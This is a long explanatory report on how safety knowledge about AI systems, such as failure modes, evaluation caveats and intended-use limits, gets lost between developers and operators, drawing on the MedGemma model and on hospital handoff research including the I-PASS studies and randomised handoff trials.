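# What is lost when an AI system passes from its builders to its operators

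## What has to pass from builder to operator, and where it can be lost

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build the system they use. A laboratory trains a general-purpose model, a software company turns the model into a product, and a hospital or bank uses the product on its patients or customers. The laboratory is the developer, or builder, and the hospital or bank is the deployer, or operator. The software company has both roles, since it operates the laboratory's model and builds the hospital's tool. At each handoff, information about the system and some of the responsibility for what it does pass to another organisation.

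Google trained MedGemma, a family of models, on medical text and images and lets others download it. The Decoder reported that Qmed Asia, a Malaysian firm, uses it to run a conversational interface to clinical treatment guidelines. A clinic that adopted such a product would be two handoffs away from Google and would probably never speak to anyone there. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain in banking, in which a bank builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model and the human resources department uses the tool to rank applicants.

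*Information Flow* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes what developers and their customers may not know about each other's side. In its example, an employer that buys an AI system to help with hiring may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants, and often only the developer can tell it. A developer that knows little about where customers will use the system may make inaccurate claims about it or leave out a limitation that matters there. A companion chapter, NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), therefore says that developers should tell deployers about intended uses, and that deployers should report back on the changes they made and the effects they saw.

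### Failure modes, caveats and limits

Three kinds of safety knowledge have to make the crossing, and MedGemma supplies an example of each.

A known failure mode is a kind of failure that the developer has already observed or has good reason to expect. MedGemma's performance can vary with prompt structure, as InfoQ (2025) noted when the models came out. Two clinics that format the same question differently may get answers of different quality.

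An evaluation caveat is a condition that limits what a test result shows, such as the population, the settings or the definition of success. Developers usually publish caveats, if at all, in a model card, a short document that describes a model's uses, test results and limits. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* reports good results from safety tests and adds that the prompts were mainly in English, so the results hardly cover a clinic that plans to work in Malay. Other caveats need some arithmetic. The larger text-only MedGemma scores 84% on AfriMed-QA, a set of medical questions from Africa, against 72% for the general-purpose model it was built on, but the test had 25 questions, so the lead is three questions.

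An intended-use limit specifies for the operator which tasks, users or conditions the system is or is not for. According to The Decoder, Google says MedGemma is a starting point for developers and that nobody should use its outputs for direct diagnosis or treatment. Google also says on its developer site that the model "isn't yet clinical-grade".

One fact can take any of these forms. "We tested it in English" is a caveat, "it gives worse advice in Malay" is a failure mode (if somebody has checked), and "use it only in English" is a limit. The limit is the easiest to follow but the least informative. An operator who receives only the limit cannot judge a borderline case, such as a patient who mixes the two languages.

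### Six points of loss

Before a fact of this sort can protect anyone, somebody has to find it, write it down, deliver it, read it, act on it, and keep it current as the system changes. It can be lost at any of these six steps, and fixing one step usually does little to fix the others.

A developer has to find a system's dangers before it can tell operators about them, and no developer finds them all before release. NTIA points out that operators use systems in unintended ways, and that fine-tuning (further training, often on the operator's own data) can reduce a danger or make it worse. More testing helps, and so does a channel for operators to report problems, because the developer of a hiring model, for example, has never seen the applicants.

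Developers also fail to record much of what they find, or record it badly. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation schemes and 21 papers with evidence on how documentation works in practice. Staff get little credit for writing documents. Some copy text from older documents, even ones about different systems. Others leave questions blank or try to reconstruct the details from memory months later. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, criticize model cards for being vague. A typical card warns that the model "may generate harmful content" but doesn't describe any failure the developer observed or the conditions that caused it. A template with a field for observed failures would help if staff had time to fill it in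 during development.

Information can also be lost in delivery, because a developer can keep a careful internal record and share none of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests as things developers know and outsiders often do not. Even published information may be scattered across several places, which *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) counts among the difficulties for firms that acquire a model. Punzi and colleagues drew up 488 questions for a company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model. When the model is closed, its maker holds some of the answers and may treat them as trade secrets. A contract might get the company those answers, but better writing would not. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose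 AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives deployers the task of using what the developer supplies and asking for what is missing.

A long and honest document can still fail if people don't read it closely. Winecoff and Bogen note that technical reports on large models can exceed 50 dense pages, and that many practitioners look at a document briefly and then ask for a meeting. That habit is sensible inside one company, but a meeting with another company is hard to get and sometimes impossible. Someone skimming the MedGemma card, for example, could miss a result that matters to them. In the passage on patient records, Google praises the gains of the largest model. Only the table shows that the smaller MedGemma scored 67.6 on the same test, below the 70.9 of the general-purpose model it came from. A clinic that wants a small model for this job needs to know that. Shorter documents for particular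 readers would help, and so would receiver synthesis, in which the receiver restates what the sender passed on and the sender corrects it.

Some people read a warning, understand it and carry on, often because nobody has told them what to do about it. Winecoff and Bogen describe an experiment in which 23 practitioners received a dataset, some with its documentation and some without. Those with the documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted, but people in both groups had trouble forming a plan to deal with them. Although the study was small and concerned data rather than finished systems, it suggests that a warning should say what to do and go to someone with the authority to do it.

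Last, all of this describes only one version of a system. Developers keep changing their systems, so NTIA wants them to update model cards and similar reports as well. Punzi and colleagues give the example of a supplier updating the model underlying a bank's recruitment tool, which shifts candidates' scores although nobody at the bank has changed the tool. Remedies include version numbers on documents, notice before a change, and a new test by the operator afterwards.

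Medicine has measured a similar series of losses on the way from published guideline to daily practice. Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, used a model with four steps: doctors have to be aware of a guideline, agree with it, adopt it and then adhere to it. Across 11 studies and 29 recommendations the median adherence was 34%, with losses at every step. The worst step depended on the kind of recommendation. For drugs, awareness was high and the big drop came between adoption and adherence; for the medical management of a condition, it came between awareness and agreement. A campaign to publicise the drug recommendations would have been mostly wasted. (The 34% is no estimate for AI, since a treatment guideline is a different thing from a warning about a machine.)

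### An invented example in numbers

Suppose an operator should act on 100 safety facts about a system. The figures below are invented, and they assume that a fact's chance of getting through one step does not depend on what happens at the others. The share of facts acted on is then the product of the shares that get through each of five steps: finding, writing, delivery, reading and action. The calculation leaves out keeping current, because that happens over time.

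If four of the steps each pass on 90% of the facts and reading passes on 30%, the developer finds 90 of the 100 facts, writes down 81 and delivers about 73. The operator's staff read about 22 and act on about 20.

| Invented case | Found | Written | Delivered | Read | Acted on | Share reaching action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 90% | about 20% |
| Perfect writing | 90% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 90% | about 22% |
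| Reading doubled | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 90% | about 39% |
| Everything perfect except reading | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Perfect writing, longer document | 90% | 100% | 90% | 25% | 90% | about 18% |

A complete document would raise the total by two percentage points, while doubling the share that people read would raise it by nearly twenty. As long as people read only 30%, improving the other steps cannot lift the total above 30%. The table's last row drops the least realistic assumption, that the steps are independent. If the developer makes the document complete by making it longer, and readers take in 25% of it instead of 30%, the operator ends up slightly worse off than before.

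Far fewer facts are acted on when there is a company in the middle of the chain. If the software company reads about 22 of the 100 facts, as above, and then writes them down and delivers them to the hospital, which reads and acts on them, all at the same rates as before, the hospital acts on about five.

Finding the weak step in a real handoff takes evidence beyond the points above, and there is not much of it about AI.

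### Hospital handoffs as a comparison

Hospitals face a similar problem several times a day, when a shift ends and the doctor who knows the patient hands over to a colleague who knows less. *Tool: Handoff*, a training page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines a handoff as a standardised way of transferring information together with authority and responsibility. The information includes how certain the diagnosis is, what has changed recently, and what to do if things go wrong. These items have rough counterparts in AI. A doubtful diagnosis is something like an evaluation caveat, and a contingency plan prepares the receiver for something like a known failure mode.

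In AHRQ's example, a resident tells the night doctor that a patient is unstable and needs respiratory treatment every two hours, with a blood test after each. They go over what to do for different results, and the night doctor has the chance to repeat the plan back. Under AHRQ's rules, the sender may not assume that the receiver has read or understood the message, and stays responsible until the receiver acknowledges it. AI developers rarely have to follow such a rule.

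Hospital handoffs are also a useful comparison because researchers have studied how they affect patients. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV* concludes that I-PASS, a structured handoff programme, probably improves patient outcomes.

The differences are large, though. Clinicians share a profession, so the word "unstable" means much the same to both doctors, while a clinic manager who reads "macro F1" in a model card doesn't share a profession with the person who wrote it. Clinicians also get a lot of practice. *Development of nursing handoff competency scale* puts nursing handoffs at two or three a day, at least, for each inpatient. Clinicians often speak face to face and hand over one patient at a time. In *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*, however, nurses with about 40 patients each explain that they cannot go bed by bed. They pass on the priorities,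 partly through a report book, and one does it by phone.

Even that report book has a known reader, whereas an AI developer writes once for thousands of strangers. Golden and Mahvar (2026) report in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* that MedGemma has been downloaded millions of times. Google cannot ask everyone who downloads it to repeat the caveats back, and it has no way of knowing what most of them plan to do.

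A developer may also lose a lot by being frank about a product, whereas a resident loses nothing by admitting that a patient is doing badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts some reasons for silence about training data as legitimate, including intellectual property, competition and security. A less comfortable reason, which Winecoff and Bogen offer as plausible but unproven, is that staff may fear legal or public-relations trouble if outsiders see a written list of possible harms. Laws in the United States and the European Union now require some disclosure, but a developer can comply while saying as little as possible.

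The hospital evidence also doesn't closely match the handoff of an AI system. The AHRQ review covers handoffs within a single unit, nearly all of them between doctors in teaching hospitals. When a patient moves to another unit, an entirely new team takes over and provides a different kind of care, and the reviewers treat that as a different sort of handoff. A model that goes from a laboratory to a bank is much more like the patient who changes units.

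## The I-PASS programme: a structured handoff tested in hospitals

I-PASS is a programme for handoffs between residents, the doctors in specialist training who do much of the round-the-clock work in teaching hospitals. Two Boston paediatricians, Christopher Landrigan and Amy Starmer, created it. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you*, they had noticed that residents learned a standard way to take a patient's history and present a case on rounds, but had almost no structure for handing over their patients when they went home.

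I-PASS is a mnemonic for what the two doctors should cover for each patient. Here is an invented handoff of a child with asthma.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | "Maya is my sickest patient, and she could get worse tonight." |
| Patient summary | "She's eight and came in this morning with an asthma attack. She's on oxygen and gets an inhaled drug every two hours. She has improved a little since noon." |
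| Action list | "Examine her at ten and check her blood result at midnight." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | "If two hours is too long for her to wait between doses, call intensive care. Don't leave it until morning." |
| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor repeats the plan, but says she will call intensive care if Maya needs the drug every hour. The day doctor corrects her: call as soon as two hours is too long. |

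Doctors without training tend to skip the last two parts. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, analysed a simulated Friday evening at the University Hospitals of Geneva, where 30 doctors received patients and later passed them on. Only two of the 30 had ever had handoff training. In 54% of the handoffs they gave, the doctors offered no contingency plan. As receivers they all asked questions, but only one restated what she had heard, and she did it for a single patient. Three senior doctors had agreed beforehand on what each handoff ought to contain. The participants passed on about half of that, while more than 60% of what they did say was not on the seniors' list. (Another three seniors might have drawn up a different list.)

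The mnemonic was one of seven elements in the programme that hospitals tested. Residents also attended a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handoffs, practised in a one-hour role-play session and completed a computer module. Senior doctors received their own training, then watched residents hand over and gave them feedback using a standard observation form. A campaign with a logo and posters was meant to keep staff using the method. Each hospital also built the I-PASS headings into a written handoff document, usually inside the electronic patient record, and expected both a written and a spoken handoff for every patient.

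### The 2014 study

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer et al., 2014) reports the main test of I-PASS, conducted in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. The researchers measured errors at each hospital for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then measured errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. They reviewed 10,740 admissions, 5,516 before I-PASS was introduced and 5,224 after.

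To count errors, a research nurse at each hospital went through the ward's medical records and orders five days a week, read the formal incident reports and asked the ward's nurses about other incidents. Residents filled in a short survey about errors after their shifts. Two physicians then classified every suspected incident without knowing whether it happened before or after I-PASS was introduced. They agreed about 70% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

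Medical errors, meaning preventable failures in the process of care, fell by 23%. Preventable adverse events, the subset of those errors that harmed the patient, fell by 30%.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Nonpreventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 (no significant change) |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
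| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 (no significant change) |
| Other errors and errors with several causes | 4.3 | 2.0 |

Medication errors made up about half of all errors at the start, and they hardly changed. Much of the improvement came from the mixed category in the table's last row. Errors in taking the history and examining the patient fell from 43 to zero, which is odd enough to raise doubt about whether staff classified incidents the same way in both periods.

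The handoffs themselves changed. The researchers checked written documents for nine items: illness severity, patient summary, to-do list, contingency plans, allergies, code status (whether to resuscitate), medications, dated laboratory results and dated vital signs. They checked recordings of spoken handoffs for the first four items and for a readback by the receiver. All fourteen measures rose significantly across the nine hospitals combined. In spoken handoffs, the reporting of illness severity and the use of readback improved at every hospital, but written to-do lists improved significantly at only five.

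The programme did not make handoffs noticeably longer. A spoken handoff took 2.4 minutes per patient before it was introduced and 2.5 after, and residents spent about the same share of their day with patients and at the computer as before. The programme did require training and time from senior doctors.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. They fell at one other and rose slightly at two, but these changes could have been due to chance. Starting rates ranged from 10.8 to 56.3 errors per 100 admissions, which may reflect differences in the patients or in how thoroughly hospitals looked for errors. The two hospitals with the highest starting rates account for much of the overall 23% fall. When the other seven are pooled without them, the fall is about 13%.

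### How much of the fall was due to I-PASS

A nonpreventable adverse event is harm from treatment that nobody carried out wrongly, such as a reaction to a drug in a child with no known allergy. A better handoff cannot prevent it. But if the children in the second period had been healthier, or the research nurses had grown tired of looking, these events should have dropped along with the preventable ones. They stayed roughly level, which makes both explanations less likely. The check is not very sensitive, though. The rates imply only about 165 such events before and 146 after, so a modest general decline could have gone unnoticed. It also doesn't rule out another improvement that reduced mistakes, such as better supervision or a change in the electronic record.

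The main weakness of the before-and-after design is that the researchers did not track errors over the same months at comparison hospitals without I-PASS, so other changes at the nine hospitals could also have affected the results. Starting the hospitals in three waves helps somewhat, since a single outside event would have reached them at different stages of the study. Matching the seasons helps too. But errors might have been falling anyway. The research nurses also knew which period they were in, and the two physicians could judge only the incidents that reached them. Starmer accepts that the design cannot establish cause, but argues that I-PASS is the most likely explanation because handoffs and safety improved together. That seems a fair reading. Researchers have since run randomised trials of similar programmes, which address the problem more directly.

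Even if I-PASS caused the whole improvement, the study cannot separate the effect of the checklist from that of the training and feedback, because every hospital received all seven elements at about the same time. Most of the improvement may have come from the five headings, or from having a senior doctor stand there and listen. The researchers chose a bundle because bundles had worked elsewhere in patient safety, and they acknowledge that this prevents them from identifying the essential elements.

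Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, including the three without a significant fall in errors, which suggests that including the right items is not always enough. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine quality items were still better 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. Those outcomes depend on much besides a handoff, so this is weak evidence against I-PASS, but it is a good reason to distinguish process outcomes from safety outcomes.

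### Thirty-two more hospitals

The doctors who led the 2014 study at each hospital had also helped to write the curriculum (Landrigan 2024, *Mentored Implementation of I-PASS for Better Handoffs and Safer Care*), so other hospitals might not have managed as well. A follow-up therefore took the programme to 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, and to adult patients as well as children (Starmer, Spector and colleagues 2023, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, online 2022).

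The hospitals paid for their own staff and got much less help than in the first study, but each still had two outside physicians as mentors, who telephoned every month, reviewed the hospital's figures and made a one-day visit. Before the programme, 20% of observed spoken handoff sessions usually or always included all five parts. The share was 52% in the first six months afterwards and 66% in the next six. For written handoffs, it rose from 10% to 47% and then to 74%. Even with coaching throughout, adoption took most of a year, and a third of the spoken sessions still fell short. This is probably the best hint that a list of headings would not have been enough by itself, although no hospital tried the list without the coaching.

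Reported harm from handoffs fell by 47%. Major events, such as organ dysfunction, a longer hospital stay or death, fell from 1.7 to 0.9 for each year a resident worked. Minor events, such as closer monitoring or passing discomfort, fell from 17.5 to 9.3.

The 47% can't be compared directly with the first study's 30%, because the two numbers measure different things. Each month the researchers asked residents how many of their recent patients had been harmed because of a problematic handoff, rather than having a research nurse go through the records. Residents returned 58.6% of the surveys. They had to remember the harm and decide whether a handoff had caused it, soon after a course on what a good handoff looks like. They may have reported more bad handoffs because they had learned to spot them, or fewer because they believed the new system worked.

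The baseline is also small, at only 245 reports. If each covered about three weeks, together they represent about 14 years of residents' work and about two dozen major events. The baseline typically lasted only one to three months, so the researchers could not match seasons as they had before, which matters because new residents arrive every summer. The study again had no control group. In community hospitals alone, the decline was not statistically significant.

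Landrigan's report to the agency that funded the work gives a fall of 42% for the same 32 hospitals. The two accounts also differ on how often receivers gave a good synthesis at the start (47% in the report, 31% in the journal). Both show change in the same direction, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Several of the researchers, including Landrigan and Starmer, now hold shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, as does Boston Children's Hospital. Starmer and colleagues disclose this and add that they designed the study before the company existed and that statisticians not involved in the company ran the analysis.

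### Where the 80% figure comes from

Very little evidence supports the claim, common in writing on handoffs, that 80% of serious medical errors involve miscommunication when one caregiver hands a patient to another. The number is striking, but it would be weak support for an argument about AI.

The claim seems to go back to a press release from October 2010, in which the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare (2010), an affiliate of the body that accredits American hospitals, announced a project on handoffs at ten hospitals. The first sentence gives the 80% as "estimated", without a source or the name of whoever estimated it. The project cannot have produced the figure, because the hospitals did not count errors. They rated handoffs, and receivers judged 37% of them inadequate.

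A few months later the project's leader, Klaus Nether, repeated the figure in *Tackling hand-off communications* (2011) and said that the Joint Commission's database of sentinel events, the most serious incidents that hospitals report, supported it. But he described the database as listing communication breakdowns among the leading causes, which doesn't give a percentage. The Center's own project document, *Improving Transitions of Care* (2014), doesn't include the 80% figure. One of the numbers it does cite, from Australia, is that 11% of the preventable events that led to permanent disability were due to communication problems.

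The figure spread anyway, and its meaning changed. Harvard Medical School, announcing the 2014 study, linked 80% of the most serious errors to communication between clinicians in general, "particularly during patient handoffs". Ten years later, Huber and colleagues wrote that ineffective handoffs are "responsible for 80%" of serious errors, which is a much stronger claim than "involve".

Clapper and Ching (2020), in *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed to communication*, traced the sources of some related figures. A presenter had seemed to blame staff communication for nearly 70% of medical errors, but when they wrote to her, she explained that she meant 70% of the errors that were due to communication. They also found a policy brief that cited a book review for a figure of 70%, though the review said "more than 80%" and was referring to miscommunication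 of every kind. Of the 42 studies they reviewed themselves, only four attributed most errors to communication. That result probably understates the role of communication, because Clapper and Ching count a handoff that fails through poor memory or an unused checklist as an error of omission or commission, and many people would call it a communication failure.

A more defensible figure comes from the Joint Commission's sentinel events. Landrigan reports that communication errors contributed to about two in three of them, and that over half of those errors involved a handoff, so handoffs contributed to somewhat more than a third of the events. Hospitals report these events voluntarily, and the events seldom have a single cause. Figures from malpractice claims cover communication of all kinds. The Joint Commission (2017) cites an estimate that it played a part in 30% of claims, while Patient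 Safety Solutions' *Communication Failures and Malpractice* (2022) describes a random sample in which the share was 49%. People who sue are hardly typical patients, so neither figure can be generalised to all medical errors.

### What an AI handoff would have to copy

A developer could put the five I-PASS headings on a model card in an afternoon, but that would copy only the mnemonic and the written tool. The hospital studies give no reason to expect those two to reduce harm by themselves.

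To claim that the I-PASS evidence supports its own handoff, a developer would need someone who knows the system to explain it to a named person at the operator, both in speech and in writing. They would cover the most dangerous known failure first and give an instruction for each failure, such as to switch the tool off and call the developer. The receiver would repeat it all back, and both sides would have been trained. An experienced colleague would observe some of these conversations and comment on them, and would still be doing so a year later. Someone would also count errors at the operator before and after the change, preferably alongside operators that had not changed anything. The people judging the errors would not know which came from the new handoff.

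A laboratory could do most of this if it sells a system to a hospital under contract, but very little if it offers its model for anyone to download. Even under a contract, the laboratory and the hospital would get little practice at handoffs, since an operator may receive a new version only a few times a year. Rehearsing invented cases might make up for some of that, as the role-play session was meant to do for residents.

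## Randomised handoff trials in wards, intensive care and operating rooms

The 2014 I-PASS study had no comparison hospitals. A randomised trial provides a comparison by having some doctors hand over in their usual way during the same months that others use the new method. Researchers can't sensibly randomise individual patients, because a doctor who has learned a better method will use it for everyone. In a cluster randomised trial, they assign whole groups, such as ward teams, to the new method or the old one. In a stepped-wedge trial, all units start with the old method and switch to the new one on staggered dates, in random order.

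In *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, the journal version of the AHRQ review, McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025) searched the literature from 2013 to mid-2024 and found only four randomised trials that tested a structured handoff within a hospital unit and measured what happened to patients.

### A medical ward in Vancouver

*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) describes a cluster trial at Vancouver General Hospital in early 2013. Six teams look after 100 to 110 patients by day, and one senior resident covers all the patients at night. The day doctors can't discuss that many patients at the end of an afternoon, so they choose whom to mention.

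The researchers drew lots to assign nine teams to a new handover method and nine to usual practice. The teams assigned to the new method got a 45-minute training session. It taught them to hand over patients who were newly admitted, dying or in a high-acuity unit, and those who had test results pending or abnormal vital signs in the past day. They also learned a mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, for what to say about each patient, and the session ended with supervised practice. After the training, the residents were supposed to meet the night doctor in a quiet room between 5:30 and 6 p.m.

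The primary outcome was how many patients the day teams handed over. Trained teams handed over 62.9 per 1,000 patient-nights and the other teams 46.9, a ratio of 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.61). The trained teams adopted the fixed time and place less fully. Only 49% of their handoffs were face to face, against 38.5% in the other group, and most of the rest were phone calls.

Errors did not fall. Reviewers who didn't know each patient's group found errors in the care of 12 of 250 patients handed over by trained teams and 8 of 196 in the comparison group, a ratio of 1.18 (0.49 to 2.82). There were 46 deaths in one group and 52 in the other (0.93; 0.63 to 1.39). Transfers to intensive care hardly differed, and the night doctors were not significantly more satisfied. But patients of the trained teams were 50% more likely to receive tests or treatment overnight (1.50; 1.12 to 2.00).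 Tam and colleagues suggest that the day doctors were passing on more instructions, which could mean better care or just more electrocardiograms.

The trial found no effect on errors, but it was far too small to show that structured handoffs don't prevent them. Its results are compatible with anything from half as many errors to nearly three times as many, and the 23% fall in the 2014 study (a ratio of 0.77) is well within that interval. The researchers would have needed roughly 6,000 handed-over patients in each group, and more after allowing for clustering, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 23% fall from an error rate of about 4%. They had 446 in total because they had chosen the trial's size to detect a change in the handoff rate.

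The way they counted errors may be a bigger problem than the numbers. Reviewers checked only the patients who had been handed over. If a day doctor forgot to mention a patient who was getting worse, and the night doctor then made a mistake, the comparison leaves out that mistake, even though the training was meant to prevent mistakes like it.

### Intensive care

UW-IPASS is the University of Washington's version of I-PASS, with a standard spoken handoff and a written one. Its stepped-wedge trial covered eight adult intensive care units in two hospital systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *Standardized handoff improves ICU provider preparedness, reduces early morning order entry* gives the sample as 106 clinicians and 1,488 handoffs between October 2015 and May 2016.

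The main question was whether clinicians felt they had the information they needed. They reported being unprepared for a shift because of a poor handoff in 10.2% of 343 handoffs under the old method and 7.2% of 740 under UW-IPASS. If each handoff is treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for this three-point fall runs from a rise of just under one point to a fall of nearly seven. A proper stepped-wedge analysis also allows for differences between units and over time, which could raise or lower the estimate. The clinicians knew which method they were using, and people who have just taken a course on handoffs may well feel better prepared.

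Early-morning orders also fell, from 106 to 78 per 100 patient-days, so people's behaviour did change, though fewer orders aren't obviously safer. Length of stay, time on a ventilator and the number of patients who needed a breathing tube reinserted did not change, and PSNet's *Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness* (2018), a summary on AHRQ's patient-safety site, reports no link between the curriculum and better patient outcomes. But these are blunt measures, because length of stay in intensive care depends mostly on how ill patients are, and a handoff could prevent several medication errors without shortening anyone's stay.

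A German trial that McCarthy and colleagues review had a better control. Doctors in seven intensive care wards used a handoff checklist called ISBAR3 on a tablet twice a day. In the control periods, they used the same tablet with a different checklist, about matters such as vaccination and insurance. Any benefit from pausing to use a tablet, or from knowing that researchers were watching, should therefore have appeared with both checklists. Across 1,038 admissions, the researchers found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmission to intensive care.

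The doctors had received only brief instructions for using the tablets, without the practice and feedback that came with I-PASS. Of the trials here, this one is the closest parallel to a developer adding better headings to a model card and doing nothing else. The result is discouraging for that approach, although one pilot study of 61 doctors is not conclusive.

### Whether to hand over at all

The trials so far assumed that a handoff would happen. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality*, tested whether the handoff itself does harm. Their trial, HandiCAP, enrolled 1,817 seriously ill patients due for major surgery of at least two hours at 12 German centres from June 2019 to June 2021. They randomly assigned half of the patients to have one anaesthetist take over completely from another during the operation. The rest were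 to keep the same anaesthetist throughout. According to Physician's Weekly, the centres had no common handoff procedure.

The counts below come from Medical Dialogues' *Handover anesthesia care does not impact mortality or postoperative complications*. The interval for deaths is a simple calculation from those counts. The other two intervals come from Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*.

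| Within 30 days of surgery | Handoff | No handoff | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 19 of 889 (2.1%) | 30 of 873 (3.4%) | 0.61 (0.34 to 1.10) |
| Readmission | 115 of 888 (13%) | 136 of 872 (16%) | 0.80 (0.61 to 1.05) |
| Serious complications | 195 of 890 (22%) | 189 of 874 (22%) | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.28) |

The odds ratio for the primary outcome, which combined all three, was 0.89 (0.72 to 1.10). If anything, patients did slightly better with a handoff, but chance could easily explain the difference.

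An earlier Canadian study had suggested otherwise. It covered 313,066 operations in Ontario between 2009 and 2015, of which 5,941 involved a complete handoff of anaesthesia care. Within 30 days, 44% of patients with a handoff had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the patients and operations cut the gap from 14 percentage points to about 7. The adjusted risk of death was 45% higher after a handoff (19% to 76%).

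If adjusting for recorded differences removed half the gap, unrecorded differences could account for much of the rest. Operations with a handoff lasted 321 minutes on average, against 199 for the others, and were more often urgent. The researchers adjusted for both. But an operation that goes badly tends to overrun, which makes it more likely to outlast the anaesthetist's shift. Trouble that led to a handoff can then look like a result of it. The records came from billing codes, which didn't include the time of the handoff or the patient's condition at that moment. Random assignment removes this problem, because trouble during the operation cannot affect which group a patient is in.

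Both results could still be correct for the handoffs studied. A handoff scheduled by a trial protocol may go better than one at the end of a long, difficult evening, when the person leaving is exhausted and the surgeon needs attention. HandiCAP also measured the net effect of replacing a tired doctor who knows the patient with a fresher one who doesn't. Information may have been lost in the German operating rooms, with the fresher doctor making up for the loss. An AI operator might compensate similarly if it knows its customers better than the developer does, but nobody should count on it.

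HandiCAP comes closer than the Vancouver trial to showing that there is no effect. As an odds ratio, the adjusted Ontario result is about 1.36, well above HandiCAP's upper limit of 1.10, so harm as large as the Ontario result is unlikely for planned handoffs in hospitals like these. A small harm is still possible. HandiCAP also didn't compare structured handoffs with unstructured ones, so it can't show whether structured ones are better.

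Zou and colleagues pooled HandiCAP with 13 observational studies, including the Ontario one, and concluded that handoffs are associated with a 44% higher risk of death or complications (23% to 69%). They acknowledge that this doesn't establish cause and that the studies disagree widely. The 44% figure, which draws on eight studies, is also hard to accept. Most of the adjusted results they list for those studies fall between about 0.9 and 1.1, the Ontario figure is 1.23, and the main exception is a study of only 927 patients. A weighted average of those numbers could hardly reach 1.44, so the pooled figure probably includes unadjusted results. Although HandiCAP is only one trial, it is a better guide than the 13 observational studies.

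### What the reviews conclude

McCarthy and colleagues rate the evidence that I-PASS reduces medical errors and adverse events as moderate certainty. In the GRADE system, which they adapted, that normally means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. They rate the evidence for SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), an older and simpler tool that nurses often use, as low certainty, so AHRQ says only that SBAR "may" improve outcomes. The journal version uses "probably" for both tools, which is too strong for SBAR.

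The moderate rating for I-PASS rests mainly on before-and-after studies. Only two of the ten studies were randomised, and in one of those, UW-IPASS, clinical outcomes did not change. In a study of an early version of the programme, errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions across 1,255 admissions, but there was no control group. Similar results from several studies do provide some support, but "moderate" is arguably generous when the studies share the same design weakness.

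The Vancouver trial affects neither rating, because McCarthy and colleagues rated a tool only if researchers had tested it in more than one study or setting, and nobody else had tested that combination. This rule is sensible because a single hospital can't show whether a method works elsewhere, but anyone who reads only the ratings will miss one of the few randomised results. McCarthy and colleagues also declined to pool the trials, because one measured preventable harm, another deaths and a third reintubation.

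Other recent reviews reach no firmer conclusions. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2024), a review in the *Journal of Hospital Medicine*, calls the literature mixed. It includes four studies of mortality, none with a significant improvement. Studies that combined a new structure with education reported benefits more often than others, which fits the suspicion that the I-PASS headings needed the accompanying training to work. A 2024 guideline for acute care surgery, summarised by PSNet, recommends standardised handoffs only conditionally, based on ten studies whose outcomes were too varied to compare easily.

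### Better handoffs and safer patients

Researchers have far more evidence that training changes handoffs than that it protects patients, partly because changes in handoffs are so much cheaper to measure. In the orthopaedic I-PASS study, which was not randomised, the improvement in handoffs lasted, but patients' outcomes did not change significantly. Stenquist and colleagues calculated that 304 handoffs would be enough to detect a five-point change in quality, and they analysed more than twice that number. They compared outcomes for 1,984 patients but concede that this may have been too few. They could not afford the daily record checks by research nurses that the 2014 study used to count errors.

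That study has other limitations. It overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic, which could have changed both the patients and their care. It could check whether an item was present in the written handoff, but not whether the item was correct. Of the staff who answered a survey, 60% believed that the new method had reduced errors and near misses, and they may be right, but nobody had counted them.

*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) found that 79% of the hospital doctors and other clinicians who answered a survey were satisfied with shift handoffs during the pilot, although they used the new written tool only 45% of the time. They stopped using it when the project ended. Some complained about filling it in for every patient, however stable, and suspected that the night staff never read it. Many developers probably have similar complaints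 about their model cards.

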